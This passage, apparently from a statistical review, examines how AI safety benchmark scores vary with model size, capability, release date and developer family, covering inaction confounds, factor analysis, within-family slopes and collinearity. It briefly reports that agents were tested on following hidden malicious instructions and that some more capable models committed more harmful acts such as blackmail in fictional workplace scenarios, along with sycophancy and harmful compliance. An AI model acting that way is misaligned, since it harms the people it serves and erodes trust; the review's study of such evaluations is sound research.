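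The usual remedy is to also give the agents harmless tasks of similar difficulty. If the weak agent completes 20% of these and the strong one 90%, dividing each agent's harm rate by its completion rate recovers the share of harmful tasks it was willing to attempt, which is 90% for the weak agent and 30% for the strong one. This works only if the harmless tasks are as hard as the harmful ones and the agents don't refuse them.

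*SafeArena* (2025) compares web agents on harmful and harmless tasks. Llama-3.2-90B struggled with both, so we can infer little about its willingness to do harm from its failure to complete harmful tasks. The benchmark's normalised score credits an agent for completing a safe task but not its harmful counterpart, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest, at 55%. Models that only answer questions can also appear safe because they fail to understand a request. *The Side Effects of Being Smart* (2026) found this in some models when it presented harmful requests through several images. Versions with stronger reasoning understood more of the prompts, and attacks on them succeeded more often.

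Strong models can also score well on safety by leaving many tasks undone, including harmless ones. *SEAM* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer through its screen. Five configurations of proprietary models carried out the harmful action in at most 3.6% of cases, compared with 17.5% to 91.6% for the other models. But three of the five completed only 24% to 66% of the harmless versions, while the other models completed at least 92%.

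Inaction probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Even if an agent had both the lowest completion rate, 24.2%, and the highest harm rate, 3.6%, dividing its harm rate by its completion rate would give about 15%, still below the other models. And GPT-6.1-sol, at its low reasoning setting, completed 83.6% of the harmless work with a harm rate of 3.6%. From the harm rate alone, readers couldn't distinguish that model from one that hardly acts.

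### Safety is several traits

These correlations would be easier to interpret if safety tests measured one underlying trait. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, tested this with 192 models and eight benchmarks. Item response theory, which comes from the design of school and aptitude tests, estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's properties together from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Their version applies the curve that Ho and colleagues fitted to whole benchmarks to single questions. The model's level on the trait, θ, replaces capability, and each question has its own difficulty and discrimination, which is how sharply it separates models above that difficulty from models below it. If a question has a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 3, a model at θ = 1 responds safely 95% of the time and a model at θ = −1 only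 5% of the time. With a discrimination of 0.5, the figures are 62% and 38%, so the answer is much weaker evidence of the model's θ.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated a separate θ for each of the eight benchmarks. They then used factor analysis on the 134 models with complete data to look for a smaller number of traits that would account for the correlations between the eight estimates. A single factor explained 47% of the variance and fitted poorly. Two factors explained 69% and three explained 77%.

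The three factors were refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Stricter models scored higher on tests of refusing harmful requests but lower on OR-Bench-Hard, which checks that models answer harmless requests that look dangerous. OR-Bench-Hard scores had correlations between −0.67 and −0.77 with scores on two of the refusal tests, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. Strictness was almost uncorrelated with truthfulness (0.01) but had a correlation of 0.65 with contextual harm.

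The third factor, contextual harm, is the least certain. One statistical check favoured two factors, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say they can't clearly decide between two and three. The tests behind this factor, AdvBench and Health-ORSC, are also the only ones in the set that score answers by searching for particular strings of text. Desai and colleagues found that a shared scoring format predicted the correlation between two tests about twice as strongly as a shared concept did. The third factor could therefore partly reflect how these tests are scored rather than a separate kind of safety.

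The split between strictness and truthfulness is enough to make an overall trend depend on the mix of tests. Suppose capability correlates at +0.8 with truthfulness and −0.4 with strictness, and that the two traits are independent and on the same scale. An average of one truthfulness test and one strictness test correlates with capability at

(0.8 − 0.4) / √2 = 0.28

With three strictness tests that all agree, and still one truthfulness test, it becomes

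(0.8 − 3 × 0.4) / √(1² + 3²) = −0.13

For the same models, safety seems to rise with capability in one average and fall in the other. A researcher who has only an overall safety score can't tell how much of its trend comes from the choice of tests.

### Direct comparisons of size

Shaik, Li and Luo (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, compared 26 small models, from 124 million to 4 billion parameters, on five benchmarks and found no consistent trend with size. Accuracy on BBQ rose with size in the Qwen 2.5 family, but the two smaller versions of GPT-2 did better than the larger ones on AirBench, a test based on regulations and company policies. Model rankings also changed from one benchmark to another. Across all 26 models, parameter count and average safety score had an ordinary correlation of 0.10 (p = 0.64).

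Much of the instability came from ambiguous answers. The scoring gives 1 for a safe response, 0 for a harmful one and 0.5 for anything ambiguous, including nonsense. A model that produced only gibberish would therefore score 0.5, higher than a fluent model that complied with most harmful requests. In a subset of 16 models, the judge marked 55% of the HarmBench answers as ambiguous, compared with 6% on Simple Safety Tests, which uses short and plainly unsafe prompts.

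With so many ambiguous answers, the order of the models can depend on how those answers are scored. Suppose one model gives 50% safe, 40% harmful and 10% ambiguous answers, and another gives 20%, 15% and 65%. If ambiguous answers count as half safe, the models score 0.55 and 0.525. Counting them as safe puts the second model ahead, 0.85 to 0.60, while counting them as harmful puts the first ahead, 0.50 to 0.20. When Shaik and colleagues varied the rule in this way, a model's rank spanned an average of 7.4 places on HarmBench, but only 0.75 on Simple Safety Tests.

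Ambiguous labels were more common for harder prompts and less coherent answers, a pattern described as a capability-safety confound. Model size was only weakly related to the share of ambiguous answers (−0.27, p = 0.18). Training a model to follow instructions was more clearly associated with a lower share (−0.49, p = 0.011).

In *SAGE*, Jindal, Shrawgi and colleagues (2025) also found no apparent trend with size, in longer conversations. They had a language model play users with 32 personalities, who tried to draw harmful content out of seven models over five to seven turns. Across 6,300 conversations, the Llama 2 models were the safest, and the Mistral and Phi-3 models were significantly less safe. GPT-4o, which Jindal and colleagues treat as the largest, did not stand out. They suggest that developers' priorities matter more than size. The Llama 2 models also refused unusually often to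 engage, so some of their advantage comes from the kind of strictness that OR-Bench-Hard penalises.

Neither result rules out a moderate effect of size. With 26 independent models, a correlation of 0.10 has a 95% interval from about −0.30 to +0.47, and the interval would be wider if the models were related. With seven models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant, so a fairly strong trend could easily go undetected. The small models also span only a 32-fold range of sizes, compared with 360-fold for Ren and colleagues' models, and a narrower range makes any trend harder to detect.

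## Does the trend hold among models from the same developer?

A trend across all models can disappear or reverse among models from the same developer. The table illustrates this with nine invented models. It gives each model's size as the base-10 logarithm of its parameter count in billions, so 0 means 1 billion, 1 means 10 billion and 2 means 100 billion.

| Family | Log sizes | Safety scores |
|---|---|---|
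| A | 0, 0.5, 1 | 52, 50, 48 |
| B | 0.5, 1, 1.5 | 62, 60, 58 |
| C | 1, 1.5, 2 | 72, 70, 68 |

Within each of the three developers' model families, the safety score falls by 4 points for each tenfold increase in size. Across families, however, the average score rises by 20 points for each tenfold increase in average size. A researcher who fits one line to all nine models gets a slope of +8 and would conclude that larger models are safer, the opposite of the trend within each family.

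The pooled slope is a weighted average of the other two:

pooled slope = w·(within-family slope) + (1 − w)·(between-family slope)

Here w is the share of the variation in log size that lies within families. For these nine models w is 0.5, so the pooled slope is (−4 + 20)/2 = 8. This weight depends on which sizes the developers release. If the sizes within each family were half as far apart, w would be 0.2 and the pooled slope would be +15.2. If they were three times as far apart, w would be 0.9 and the pooled slope would be −1.6, so the pooled trend would change sign even though both underlying slopes stayed the same.

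### One regression for both slopes

A researcher can estimate the two slopes separately by splitting each model's size into its family's average and its own deviation from that average:

score_ij = a + β_W·(x_ij − x̄_j) + β_B·x̄_j + u_j + e_ij

Here x_ij is the log size of model i in family j, x̄_j is the family's average, u_j is the effect of other differences between families, and e_ij is the remaining scatter. For the nine models, the within-family slope β_W is −4 and the between-family slope β_B is +20. Bell, Jones and Fairbrother (2017) argue in *Understanding and misunderstanding group mean centering* that this centring should be standard practice for grouped data. They point out that a regression on uncentred size forces the two slopes to be equal.

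A mixed-effects model that gives each family its own baseline still mixes the slopes within and between families if it uses uncentred size. Its slope is a weighted average of the two, with less weight on the between-family slope than before. Suppose the variance of the scatter within families equals the variance between families that average size doesn't explain. With three models per family, the between-family variation then counts a quarter as much as before, and the slope is (−4 + 0.25 × 20)/1.25 = +0.8, which is close to zero and describes neither relationship.

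*Causal Inference With Observational Data and Unobserved Confounding Variables* (Byrnes and Dee, 2025) warns ecologists about the same mistake. It uses a hypothetical study of how temperature affects the number of snails along a coast. Ocean currents influence both the temperature at each site and the number of young snails that arrive there. A mixed-effects model with a random baseline for each site assumes that these baselines are unrelated to temperature, which is false here. Comparing plots within a site removes the effect of everything the plots share, even if nobody has measured it.

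In the same way, β_W excludes the effects of a developer's refusal policy or choice of training text, provided these are the same for the whole family, but it still includes the effects of anything that varies with size within the family. For example, a developer might train its small models on the outputs of its largest one, or put more safety work into the model it expects most people to use. β_W therefore describes what happens when a developer moves to a larger model in its usual way, which may not be the effect of extra parameters alone.

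β_B is harder to interpret, because it mixes any effect of size with everything else that distinguishes the families. Developer C might simply have more money for both computing and safety. In the example, β_B also rests on only three points. Byrnes and Dee say that coefficients on group averages shouldn't count as strong evidence for or against a causal hypothesis. They can still help with prediction, for instance if a buyer knows which family a model belongs to but has no safety results for it.

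The contextual effect, β_B − β_W, measures how scores differ between models of equal size from families of different average size. In the example, the 10-billion-parameter models score 48 in family A, 60 in B and 72 in C, a rise of 24 points for each tenfold increase in the family's average size. Bell and colleagues give an example from schools, where more able pupils rate their academic ability higher, but among equally able pupils, those with very able classmates rate theirs lower.

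Van de Pol and Wright (2009), in *A simple method for distinguishing within- versus between-subject effects using mixed models*, apply centring to repeated observations of the same animals to separate an individual's flexible responses from fixed differences between individuals. But *Collision between biological process and statistical analysis revealed by mean centring* warns that the method assumes responses depend on the distance from the group's average, not on the absolute value. A 10-billion-parameter model is the largest in family A and the smallest in family C. If safety rose with size up to 10 billion parameters and then levelled off, it would rise throughout A and stay flat throughout C, and a single β_W would be wrong for both.

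### Capability and safety in 41 models

The most detailed comparison within developers comes from Wang and colleagues, who used capability instead of size. They wanted to know whether one safety score for AI agents can stand in for another. Their first panel had up to 22 models from nine developers, all released in 2024 and 2025, and they ran four existing tests on it:

- R-Judge asks a model whether recorded agent sessions were unsafe.
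- InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an agent ignores malicious instructions hidden in the material it works with.
- AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks.

Only five models completed AgentDojo, too few for a comparison. Wang and colleagues also measured three outcomes outside these tests: success at simulated retail tasks, avoidance of harmful acts, such as blackmail, in fictional workplace scenarios, and resistance to harmful requests written to get past safeguards.

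Wang and colleagues scored each model's capability by averaging its standardised results on two knowledge tests, 500 questions from MMLU and 198 harder science questions from GPQA. The score correlated at +0.60 with success at the retail tasks but at −0.44 with safe behaviour in the workplace scenarios, so more capable models tended to do the ordinary work better but commit more of the harmful acts. The −0.44 is uncertain, with a 95% interval from −0.85 to +0.09. The difference between the two correlations is more certain, and it persisted when they left out any one developer. Capability was almost unrelated to resisting harmful requests (+0.08).

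They then calculated partial correlations on ranks to see whether the safety tests predict anything that capability doesn't. With capability held fixed, none of the three widely completed tests was detectably related to success at the retail tasks. The strongest partial correlation was −0.23, for AgentHarm. For the workplace scenarios, the partial correlations were +0.37 for R-Judge (scored by how often a model correctly clears a harmless session), +0.28 for InjecAgent and +0.13 for AgentHarm, and none was statistically significant. With 18 models, a correlation has to be about 0.62 to have an 80% chance of being detected, so the analysis could have missed moderate relationships.

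Only the partial correlation between AgentHarm scores and resisting harmful requests was clearly different from zero. It was +0.72, with an interval from +0.17 to +0.97 when Wang and colleagues resampled whole developers. Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so this mainly shows that similar tests give similar results.

In July 2026, Wang and colleagues expanded the panel to 41 models from 12 developers. The workplace test used 40 of them because one model's answers were cut off too often. The correlation between capability and workplace safety weakened from −0.44 to −0.16, and among the 19 new models alone it was +0.07. The interval for the change includes zero, so the weakening might be due to chance. A different mix of developers doesn't seem to explain it, since subsets with the original mix had a median correlation of −0.17. The correlation between capability and resisting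 harmful requests rose from +0.08 to +0.34.

Six developers had at least four models each, enough for a rough correlation within each developer.

| Developer | Capability and workplace safety | Capability and resisting harmful requests | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | +0.59 | +0.64 | 8 |
| Anthropic | +0.71 | +0.67 | 5 |
| Qwen | −0.90 | +0.80 | 5 |
| Google | −0.60 | −0.40 | 4 |
| Meta | −0.40 | −0.40 | 4 |
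| Mistral | −1.00 | −0.40 | 4 |
| Weighted average | −0.14 | +0.26 | |

The averages are close to the pooled correlations of −0.16 and +0.34, so these data show no reversal like the one in the nine invented models. But the average of −0.14 doesn't describe any developer well. More capable models from Anthropic and OpenAI behaved better in the workplace scenarios, while those from the other four developers behaved worse. Qwen's more capable models behaved worse in those scenarios but were better at resisting harmful requests.

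Each of these correlations is very uncertain. If capability and safety were unrelated, rank correlations would scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 1), or 0.58 for four models, 0.50 for five and 0.38 for eight. All twelve correlations are within two standard deviations of zero. With four models, even a perfect correlation like Mistral's, positive or negative, occurs by chance one time in twelve. But as a group, the six workplace correlations are farther from zero than chance would usually produce, so some of the disagreement between developers is probably real.

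The table also doesn't isolate the effect of size. One developer's models can come from different generations, so a more capable model may also be newer.

### How much depends on the developer

Models with similar capability can behave very differently. OpenAI's o3-mini, xAI's Grok-4.3 and DeepSeek-V3 all had capability scores near 0.8, but their workplace safety scores were 0.99, 0.70 and 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1.

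Wang and colleagues adjusted the safety ranks for capability, then compared the seven developers that had at least three models. Developer accounted for 51% of the remaining variation in workplace safety and 67% in resisting harmful requests. Sorting the 33 models into seven groups at random would account for about 19%, so they also report effect sizes corrected for the number of groups, which are 0.34 for workplace safety and 0.57 for resisting harmful requests. When they left out one developer at a time, the corrected values ranged from 0.27 to 0.39 for workplace safety and from 0.41 to 0.69 for resisting harmful requests.

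Wang and colleagues used the two-step residual method that biologists criticise. They estimated the capability slope from the whole sample, so the developer effects are more likely to be too small than too large. These effects are still only associations, because the capability score covers knowledge but not planning or tool use, and developers may differ in those too.

Some other studies also find that model family matters more than size. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) tested how steady 15 models' moral answers are while they play a character. Family explained nearly all the variation in steadiness, and size had no visible effect. Family also explained 54% of the variation in how much the answers change from one character to another, but this wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.137). Grouping 15 models into six families at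 random would explain about 36%.

*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports that refusal behaviour varies less within model families than between them, even across generations and sizes, and suggests that safety training affects refusal more than scale does. But with so few generations per family, the test results were not statistically significant (p = 0.07 and 0.14).

Family doesn't always matter this much. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested 34 models from seven families, with 0.5 to 685 billion parameters, on 200 radiology questions. Each model answered the questions under six conditions, such as with no supporting material or with a clinician's summary of the evidence. The condition accounted for 45% of the variation in high-risk errors and family for only 8%. The other 47% includes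 differences between models of the same family, some of which could be due to size. Wrong answers about scans probably depend more on the information a model has learned or been given than on its developer's policy about refusing requests.

### Why seven models are too few

Wang and colleagues also found that one of their early results disappeared when they tested more models. With seven models, R-Judge and AgentHarm scores had a correlation of −0.64, as if models that are good at clearing harmless sessions were more willing to do harm. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they repeatedly drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

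That is roughly what we would expect by chance. Two unrelated rankings of seven models correlate at 0.5 or more, in either direction, about 25% of the time. With 18 models, this happens about 3% of the time. But the 18 models come from only eight developers, so they aren't independent. Leaving out one developer changed the correlation from +0.02 to between −0.22 and +0.39, depending on which developer was left out.

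Two of their other early correlations also shrank. The correlation between MMLU and the share of harmless sessions that a model clears fell from 0.85 with nine models to 0.16 with 20. The partial correlation between that share and workplace safety fell from 0.41 with 18 models to 0.23 with 25. Researchers are more likely to notice and pursue an early correlation if it is large, but a large correlation in a small sample is usually partly due to luck, so it tends to shrink when they add more models.

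Most published trends within a family rest on even fewer models, such as the four in Gemma-3.

### Larger and smaller models of one family

Wang and colleagues' AgentHarm scores, where higher is safer, include a few comparisons of size within one generation. Larger models were safer in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, where GPT-4.1 scored 0.60, GPT-4.1-mini 0.51 and GPT-4.1-nano, the smallest, 0.42. The reverse was true in Meta's Llama 3.1, where the 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.89 and the 70-billion-parameter model 0.78. Some of the smaller Llama's advantage may come from failing at harmful tasks, which AgentHarm counts as safe.

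Results from other tests also point in different directions:

- *SafeRBench* found consistent gains in safety with size in the DeepSeek and Qwen-3 series, but suggests that further scaling can undo some of the gain by making models too eager to help.
- *SABER* (2026), a test of coding agents, found almost no trend in Qwen3.5. The rate of harmful actions was 78.6% with 9 billion parameters, 77.3% with 35 billion and 73.4% with 397 billion. That is a fall of about 3 points for each tenfold increase in size.
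- *SSP-Bench* found larger Gemma-3 models less safe and describes one way this happens. The larger model writes an ethical disclaimer and then gives the harmful answer in full. In one example, the smallest model simply refused.

The trend can even reverse between generations of one model family. Keough (2026), in *The Granularity Gap*, scored 8,830 responses from Google's Gemini models for sycophancy, the tendency to please the user at the expense of the truth. Scores ran from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). In generation 2.5, the larger Pro model did worse than the smaller Flash (1.94 versus 1.71). In generation 3.0, Pro did slightly better (1.46 versus 1.53). That 0.07 difference is small, and the model that scored the responses was itself a Gemini model. The human check on its scores was also weak, because the five raters were Keough, three family members and one other acquaintance. Still, a researcher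 who tested only one generation could have reported either trend, depending on which generation they tested.

*S-EVAL* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared ten models from the Qwen, Vicuna and LLaMA-2 families on 1,000 risky prompts in English. In all three families, safety rose with size at first, then fell at the largest size. Yuan and colleagues proposed that each family has a threshold beyond which adding parameters may stop improving safety or may reduce it.

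The evidence for a threshold is stronger in LLaMA-2 than in Qwen. LLaMA-2 scored 85.1% with 13 billion parameters and 77.2% with 70 billion, a drop of 7.9 points. Qwen scored 47.6% with 1.8 billion, 73.5% with 14 billion and 71.5% with 72 billion. With 1,000 prompts, the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 2 points, so Qwen's 2.0-point drop between the two larger models could be due to chance. On the Chinese versions of the same prompts, Qwen's scores kept rising with size, from 60.5% to 66.5% to 73.1%.

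Noisy measurement could explain the mixed directions. Vega-Barbas, Mora-Valenciano and colleagues (2026), in *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices*, largely avoided that problem, although they measured dissent, not safety. They had each of 16 models write 30 texts about each of 15 fictional psychotherapy cases. A model's dissent was 1 minus the average similarity of its text to the other models' texts. Four families had both a larger and a smaller model.

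| Family | More dissent in | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | the smaller model | 0.0070 |
| Mistral | the smaller model | 0.0120 |
| Gemma | the larger model | 0.0024 |
| DeepSeek | the larger model | 0.0061 |

All four differences were clearly distinguishable from zero. They were also not trivial, since average dissent ranged only from 0.082 to 0.118 across the 16 models. Better measurement would therefore not make these families agree, at least on this trait.

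Dissent also depends on which other models take part. GPT-4o was the most frequent dissenter in 67% of runs when Vega-Barbas and colleagues compared three models, but in only 20% when they compared sixteen. A model's safety score doesn't depend on the other models if each model answers separately and is scored without reference to the others' answers, but its rank and its score relative to the panel's average still do.

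### When families have different slopes

Biologists face the same difficulty when a trait scales differently in different groups, as with the leg bones of birds from cold and warm places. For AI models, a regression can let every family have its own slope:

score_ij = a + (β_W + v_j)·(x_ij − x̄_j) + β_B·x̄_j + u_j + e_ij

The new term v_j is the difference between family j's slope and the average slope β_W. Leaving it out when slopes differ makes the interval for β_W too narrow, because the regression then treats differences in slope between families as ordinary scatter between models.

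In the scores that Yuan and colleagues published, the direction of the trend differs between model families. On the English prompts, a straight line fitted to the scores of Qwen's three sizes rises by 15.5 points for each tenfold increase in size. The line for LLaMA-2 falls by 10.8 points, and the line for LLaMA-3, which scored 69.1% with 8 billion parameters and 54.7% with 70 billion, falls by 15.3.

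A regression that fits one common within-family slope gives +5.2, because Qwen covers the widest range of sizes and so gets the most weight. Weighting the three families equally gives an average slope of −3.5. The sign of the average effect of size therefore depends on how the families are weighted, a choice unrelated to safety.

If the three families were a random sample of all families, the 95% interval for the average slope would run from about −45 to +38. Even that is too narrow, since two of the three come from Meta. More prompts would measure each family's slope more precisely but would hardly narrow the interval, because most of its width comes from differences between the families' slopes. To narrow it, researchers would need models from more developers, each with several sizes. A developer that only wants to predict its own next model can rely on its own family's slope, as long as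 its training methods stay the same.

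## Can the effect of size be told apart from that of release date?

Training methods change often, even within one company, and researchers usually use release date as a proxy for those changes. They can include both size and date in one regression, as biologists do with body mass and temperature. How well this separates the two effects depends mainly on which models are in the sample.

### Why correlated predictors are hard to separate

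Statisticians call two predictors collinear when they rise and fall together. A correlation of r between model size and release date, like one between body size and climate, multiplies the variance of each coefficient by 1/(1 − r²), the variance inflation factor. At r = 0.8, this factor is 2.8, which makes standard errors about 1.7 times as large as with uncorrelated predictors. At r = 0.95, standard errors are 3.2 times as large.

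Collinearity between size and release date mostly makes their separate effects harder to estimate, not their combined effect. If both predictors are standardized and their correlation is 0.8, the standard error of the difference between their coefficients is three times that of the sum. A researcher may therefore be fairly sure that large new models score 12 points higher than small old ones, but not whether size accounts for two of those points or ten.

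The models that settle the question are the small new ones and the large old ones. Each model adds information about the effect of size in proportion to the square of

size − r·date

which is the part of its size that its date doesn't predict. At r = 0.8, a model one standard deviation above average in both size and date has a value of 0.2, or 0.04 when squared. A model equally large but one standard deviation older than average has a value of 1.8, or 3.24 when squared. One large old model is therefore worth as much as 81 large new ones for estimating the effect of size.

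This makes the choice of models more important than their number. Suppose a researcher has 40 models, with a correlation of 0.8 between size and release date, and can test eight more. Eight models with the same mix of sizes and dates would reduce the standard error for size by about 9%. Four large old models and four small new ones would reduce it by 37%.

In *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026) say they can't separate the effect of size from that of release date, because none of their 2024 models belonged to the largest size class, while three of the six 2026 models did. They measured how often 18 language models pick the same sentences of a web page as the most important, which is not a test of safety. After correction for sentence position and length, agreement was 0.056 between two models from 2024 and 0.178 between two from 2026.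 It also rose with size, from 0.041 between two small models to 0.164 between two of the largest class.

They later added four models from one company, in the same size class and released within a few months of each other. Agreement did not rise with release date among these models, but a few months may be too short to show a trend that takes two years.

### Size and date in 45 open-weight models

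The hospital-robot study by Nakao and Takemoto comes closest to separating the effects of size and release date on a safety score. It tested 72 models released between January 2024 and April 2026. On average, the models broke the medical principles in 54.4% of their responses to the 270 harmful instructions, with individual models ranging from 6.3% to 98.1%.

The rank correlation of −0.61 between violations and release date across all 72 models overstates the trend with date. The correlation was only −0.40 among proprietary models and −0.46 among open-weight ones. The pooled correlation is stronger, probably because the proprietary models were both newer on average and much safer.

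To estimate the two effects together, Nakao and Takemoto fitted a mixed-effects model with a separate baseline for each family:

violation rate = a + b·log(size) + c·date + family baseline + error

The analysis excluded families with only one model, leaving 45 models in four families. Size and release date were both standardized, so each coefficient gives the change in violation rate for a one standard deviation increase in size or date.

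| Predictor | Change in violation rate | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | −10.5 points | 2.5 | −15.4 to −5.5 |
| Release date | −13.0 points | 2.3 | −17.6 to −8.5 |

Larger models thus had fewer violations than smaller ones of the same age, and newer models had fewer than older ones of the same size. The coefficients don't show whether size or date matters more, because they differ by 2.5 points, with a standard error of about 3. They also depend on how widely the models in the sample vary in size and date. If the models had covered twice the period and progress had continued at the same pace, the coefficient for date would have been about twice as large.

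As a check, Nakao and Takemoto repeated the analysis on the 12,150 individual responses. An increase of one standard deviation in size reduced the odds of a violation by about 46%, and the same increase in release date reduced them by about 50%. This supports the result but adds little evidence, because the responses come from the same 45 models.

Collinearity was not a serious problem here. With 45 models and this much scatter, the standard errors would be about 2.2 points if size and release date were uncorrelated, and those in the table are only slightly larger, at 2.5 and 2.3. The correlation between size and date was therefore probably between about −0.45 and 0.45, which would make the variance inflation factor at most 1.25.

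The correlation between size and release date may even have been negative. If it had been +0.3, the two coefficients would imply simple correlations with violations of about −0.60 for size and −0.67 for date. A correlation of −0.3 would imply −0.32 and −0.48, which are much closer to the actual rank correlations among open-weight models, −0.36 and −0.46. This comparison is rough because it mixes rank correlations with ordinary ones, but it suggests that the newer open-weight models were somewhat smaller. If so, leaving out release date would make the effect of size look smaller than it is.

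The sample includes some large old models, namely 70-billion-parameter Llama models from 2024. Including them helps separate the effect of size from that of release date, but it makes the answer depend heavily on one company's models.

### Why family seemed not to matter

The estimated variance between family baselines was zero. Nakao and Takemoto infer that size and recency largely explain the differences between open-weight families, though they call this suggestive because there were only four families.

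Four families are too few to establish that baselines do not differ between families. Suppose each family had 11 models, with the same scatter as in this study, and the true baselines differed with a standard deviation of 5 points. The estimated variance between families would still be zero in about 28% of samples. With a standard deviation of 10 points, almost as large as the effect of size, it would be zero in about 8%.

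Family also overlaps with date, since all the Llama models descend from 2024 series. Their average violation rate was 80.7%, well above the 64.4% for Gemma and 63.4% for Qwen. The difference could come from the age of the Llama models or from the way Meta trained them. Without newer Llama models, the regression can hardly separate these explanations, so the coefficient for date would include most of any lasting difference between Meta and the other developers.

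Many of the models are also closely related. Fourteen of the 45 are medical versions of general-purpose models, which Google and several other developers made by training the originals further on medical material. This extra training had no consistent effect on safety, since violations fell in only seven of the 14 pairs. Despite these relationships, the regression treats all 45 models as independent because its family variance is zero. Leaving out the medical versions would raise the standard errors by about 20%, too little to change the conclusion about size. The size effect would lose statistical significance only if the 45 models provided no more information than about 13 independent ones.

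The regression excludes proprietary models because their sizes are secret, but these models include the most distinctive families. Claude models had an average violation rate of 13.5%, with a standard deviation of only 5.9 points, while Gemini models averaged 28.0% and GPT models 36.9%. Before any adjustment, family accounts for about 61% of the variation in rank among all 72 models.

In their audit of agent safety, Wang and colleagues found that developer still mattered after they adjusted for capability, with effect sizes of 0.34 for workplace safety and 0.57 for resisting harmful requests. This doesn't contradict Nakao and Takemoto's estimate of zero effect for model family, because Wang and colleagues included proprietary models, used different tests and did not adjust for release date. Some of the differences they found between developers may therefore be due to release date. Nakao and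 Takemoto studied four open-weight families on a single task, refusing harmful orders. They have fairly good evidence that size affects performance on that task, but weak evidence that family doesn't.

### Release order and the word "right?"

Another way to handle family is to look for a trend with date inside each one. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, did this with 106 models and a question about agreeableness. Each model had to answer yes or no to questions about 20 everyday decisions, such as what to name a cat. Parikh compared a neutral question ("Is Luna the better choice?") with a version that fishes for agreement ("Luna is the better choice, right?"). The tag effect is

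share of yes answers with "right?" − share of yes answers to the neutral question

A positive value means the model agrees more when the user seeks agreement. Parikh asked about both options in every decision, so a model's own preference for one name cancels out.

To measure the trend with release date, Parikh calculated the rank correlation between release order and tag effect within each of the six main families, then averaged the correlations. The result depended on how the question was worded.

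| Neutral question | Yes answers | Average tag effect | Correlation with release order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Luna the better choice? | 48% | −7.1 points | −0.50 |
| The same, after naming both options | 31% | −1.4 points | −0.32 |
| Should I go with Luna? | 71% | −17.0 points | −0.11 |

Under the first wording, GPT models went from +4 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo to −28 for GPT-6.1 Sol, and Claude models went from +7 for Claude 3 Haiku to −39 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. The correlation with release order stayed significant when Parikh left out any one family. Under the second wording, it was not significant without the GPT models. Under the third, both old and new models agreed less when "right?" was added, and release order had almost no predictive value (p = 0.42).

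The wording matters partly because it changes how often models answer yes to the neutral question. When a wording raised that share by 10 points, the share of yes answers to "right?" rose by only about 6, so the tag effect, which is the difference between the two, fell by about 4. A safety score that subtracts a neutral condition can therefore show a clear trend with release date under one wording and no trend under another, even for the same models.

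The new models' resistance also seems to be specific to the "right?" phrasing. When the user said "I've settled on Luna" before asking the neutral question, 105 of the 106 models, including those that resisted "right?" most strongly, agreed more often, by 24 points on average. So the trend in the first row is not good evidence that newer models generally resist pressure to agree.

Parikh says release date and capability can't be separated in these data, because newer models are usually more capable and developers of closed models don't publish sizes. Anthropic's small models provide a partial check. They went from +7 points for Claude 3 Haiku to −19 for Haiku 4.5 and −14 for Haiku 5.5, so something other than size class probably changed, although the newer Haiku models are also more capable than the first.

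The trend is also supported by less evidence than a sample of 106 independent models would provide. Parikh describes the effective sample for the trend as model families rather than individual models. Suppose a developer releases ten models and changes its training once, after the fifth. If the first five models all behave one way and the last five all behave another way, a test that shuffles the release order gives a p-value of 2/252, or about 0.8%. A single training decision can therefore produce what looks like strong evidence of a trend over time.

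### When a change of size looks like a trend over time

Release order can also reflect differences in size within a family, because a developer's latest model may belong to a different tier from its earlier ones, as when Google's smaller Flash models follow its larger Pro models. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) shows how much this can matter for word choice, a trait unrelated to safety.

In that study, 105 models gave one-word answers to 96 prompts such as "Name a tree." Each model's score measures how unusual its answers are, in bits:

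score = average of −log₂(share of other models' answers that match)

Each extra bit in a model's score means its answers are half as common among the other models. Across 58 models from six major providers, newer models tended to give more conventional answers, with a within-family correlation of −0.27 between release order and score (p = 0.042). When Parikh compared small models only with small ones and flagships only with flagships, the correlation weakened to −0.12 and was no longer significant (p = 0.42).

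Mixing tiers therefore accounted for part of the trend. But the result depends a lot on Claude, whose recent flagships gave less conventional answers than earlier ones. Without Claude, the correlation was −0.42 before adjusting for tier and −0.40 after. Parikh chose to leave Claude out after seeing the data, so this is weak evidence that tier doesn't matter.

Two models in the study are the same size but have different release dates. DeepSeek built V3.2 from the same base model as its earlier V3-0324, using further training and a new reinforcement learning recipe. The score rose from 1.61 to 3.23 bits, which means V3.2's answers were about a third as common among other models as V3-0324's were. In a regression, this change would count as an effect of release date, although it came from the later training.

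### What a release date stands for

Release date is partly a proxy for training data. Newer models learn from newer text, which may include the safety tests themselves. Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, warns that fixed public prompts can enter later models' training data and recommends adding new ones. A model trained on a safety test may score better on it without being safer in other situations.

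Later stages of training also change over time. Four open projects publish versions of their models from different training stages, and none of those versions resisted "right?" as the newer commercial models did. Parikh suggests that the commercial models may go through a training step that the open projects lack, but the data can't show what it is.

Some changes result from deliberate policy. After users complained that an April 2025 version of GPT-4o flattered them, OpenAI withdrew it and began to train against sycophancy. Such a decision can change scores abruptly, but a linear term for date represents only steady progress. If a company also released its first very large model just after the change, the regression could make size appear responsible for some of the improvement.

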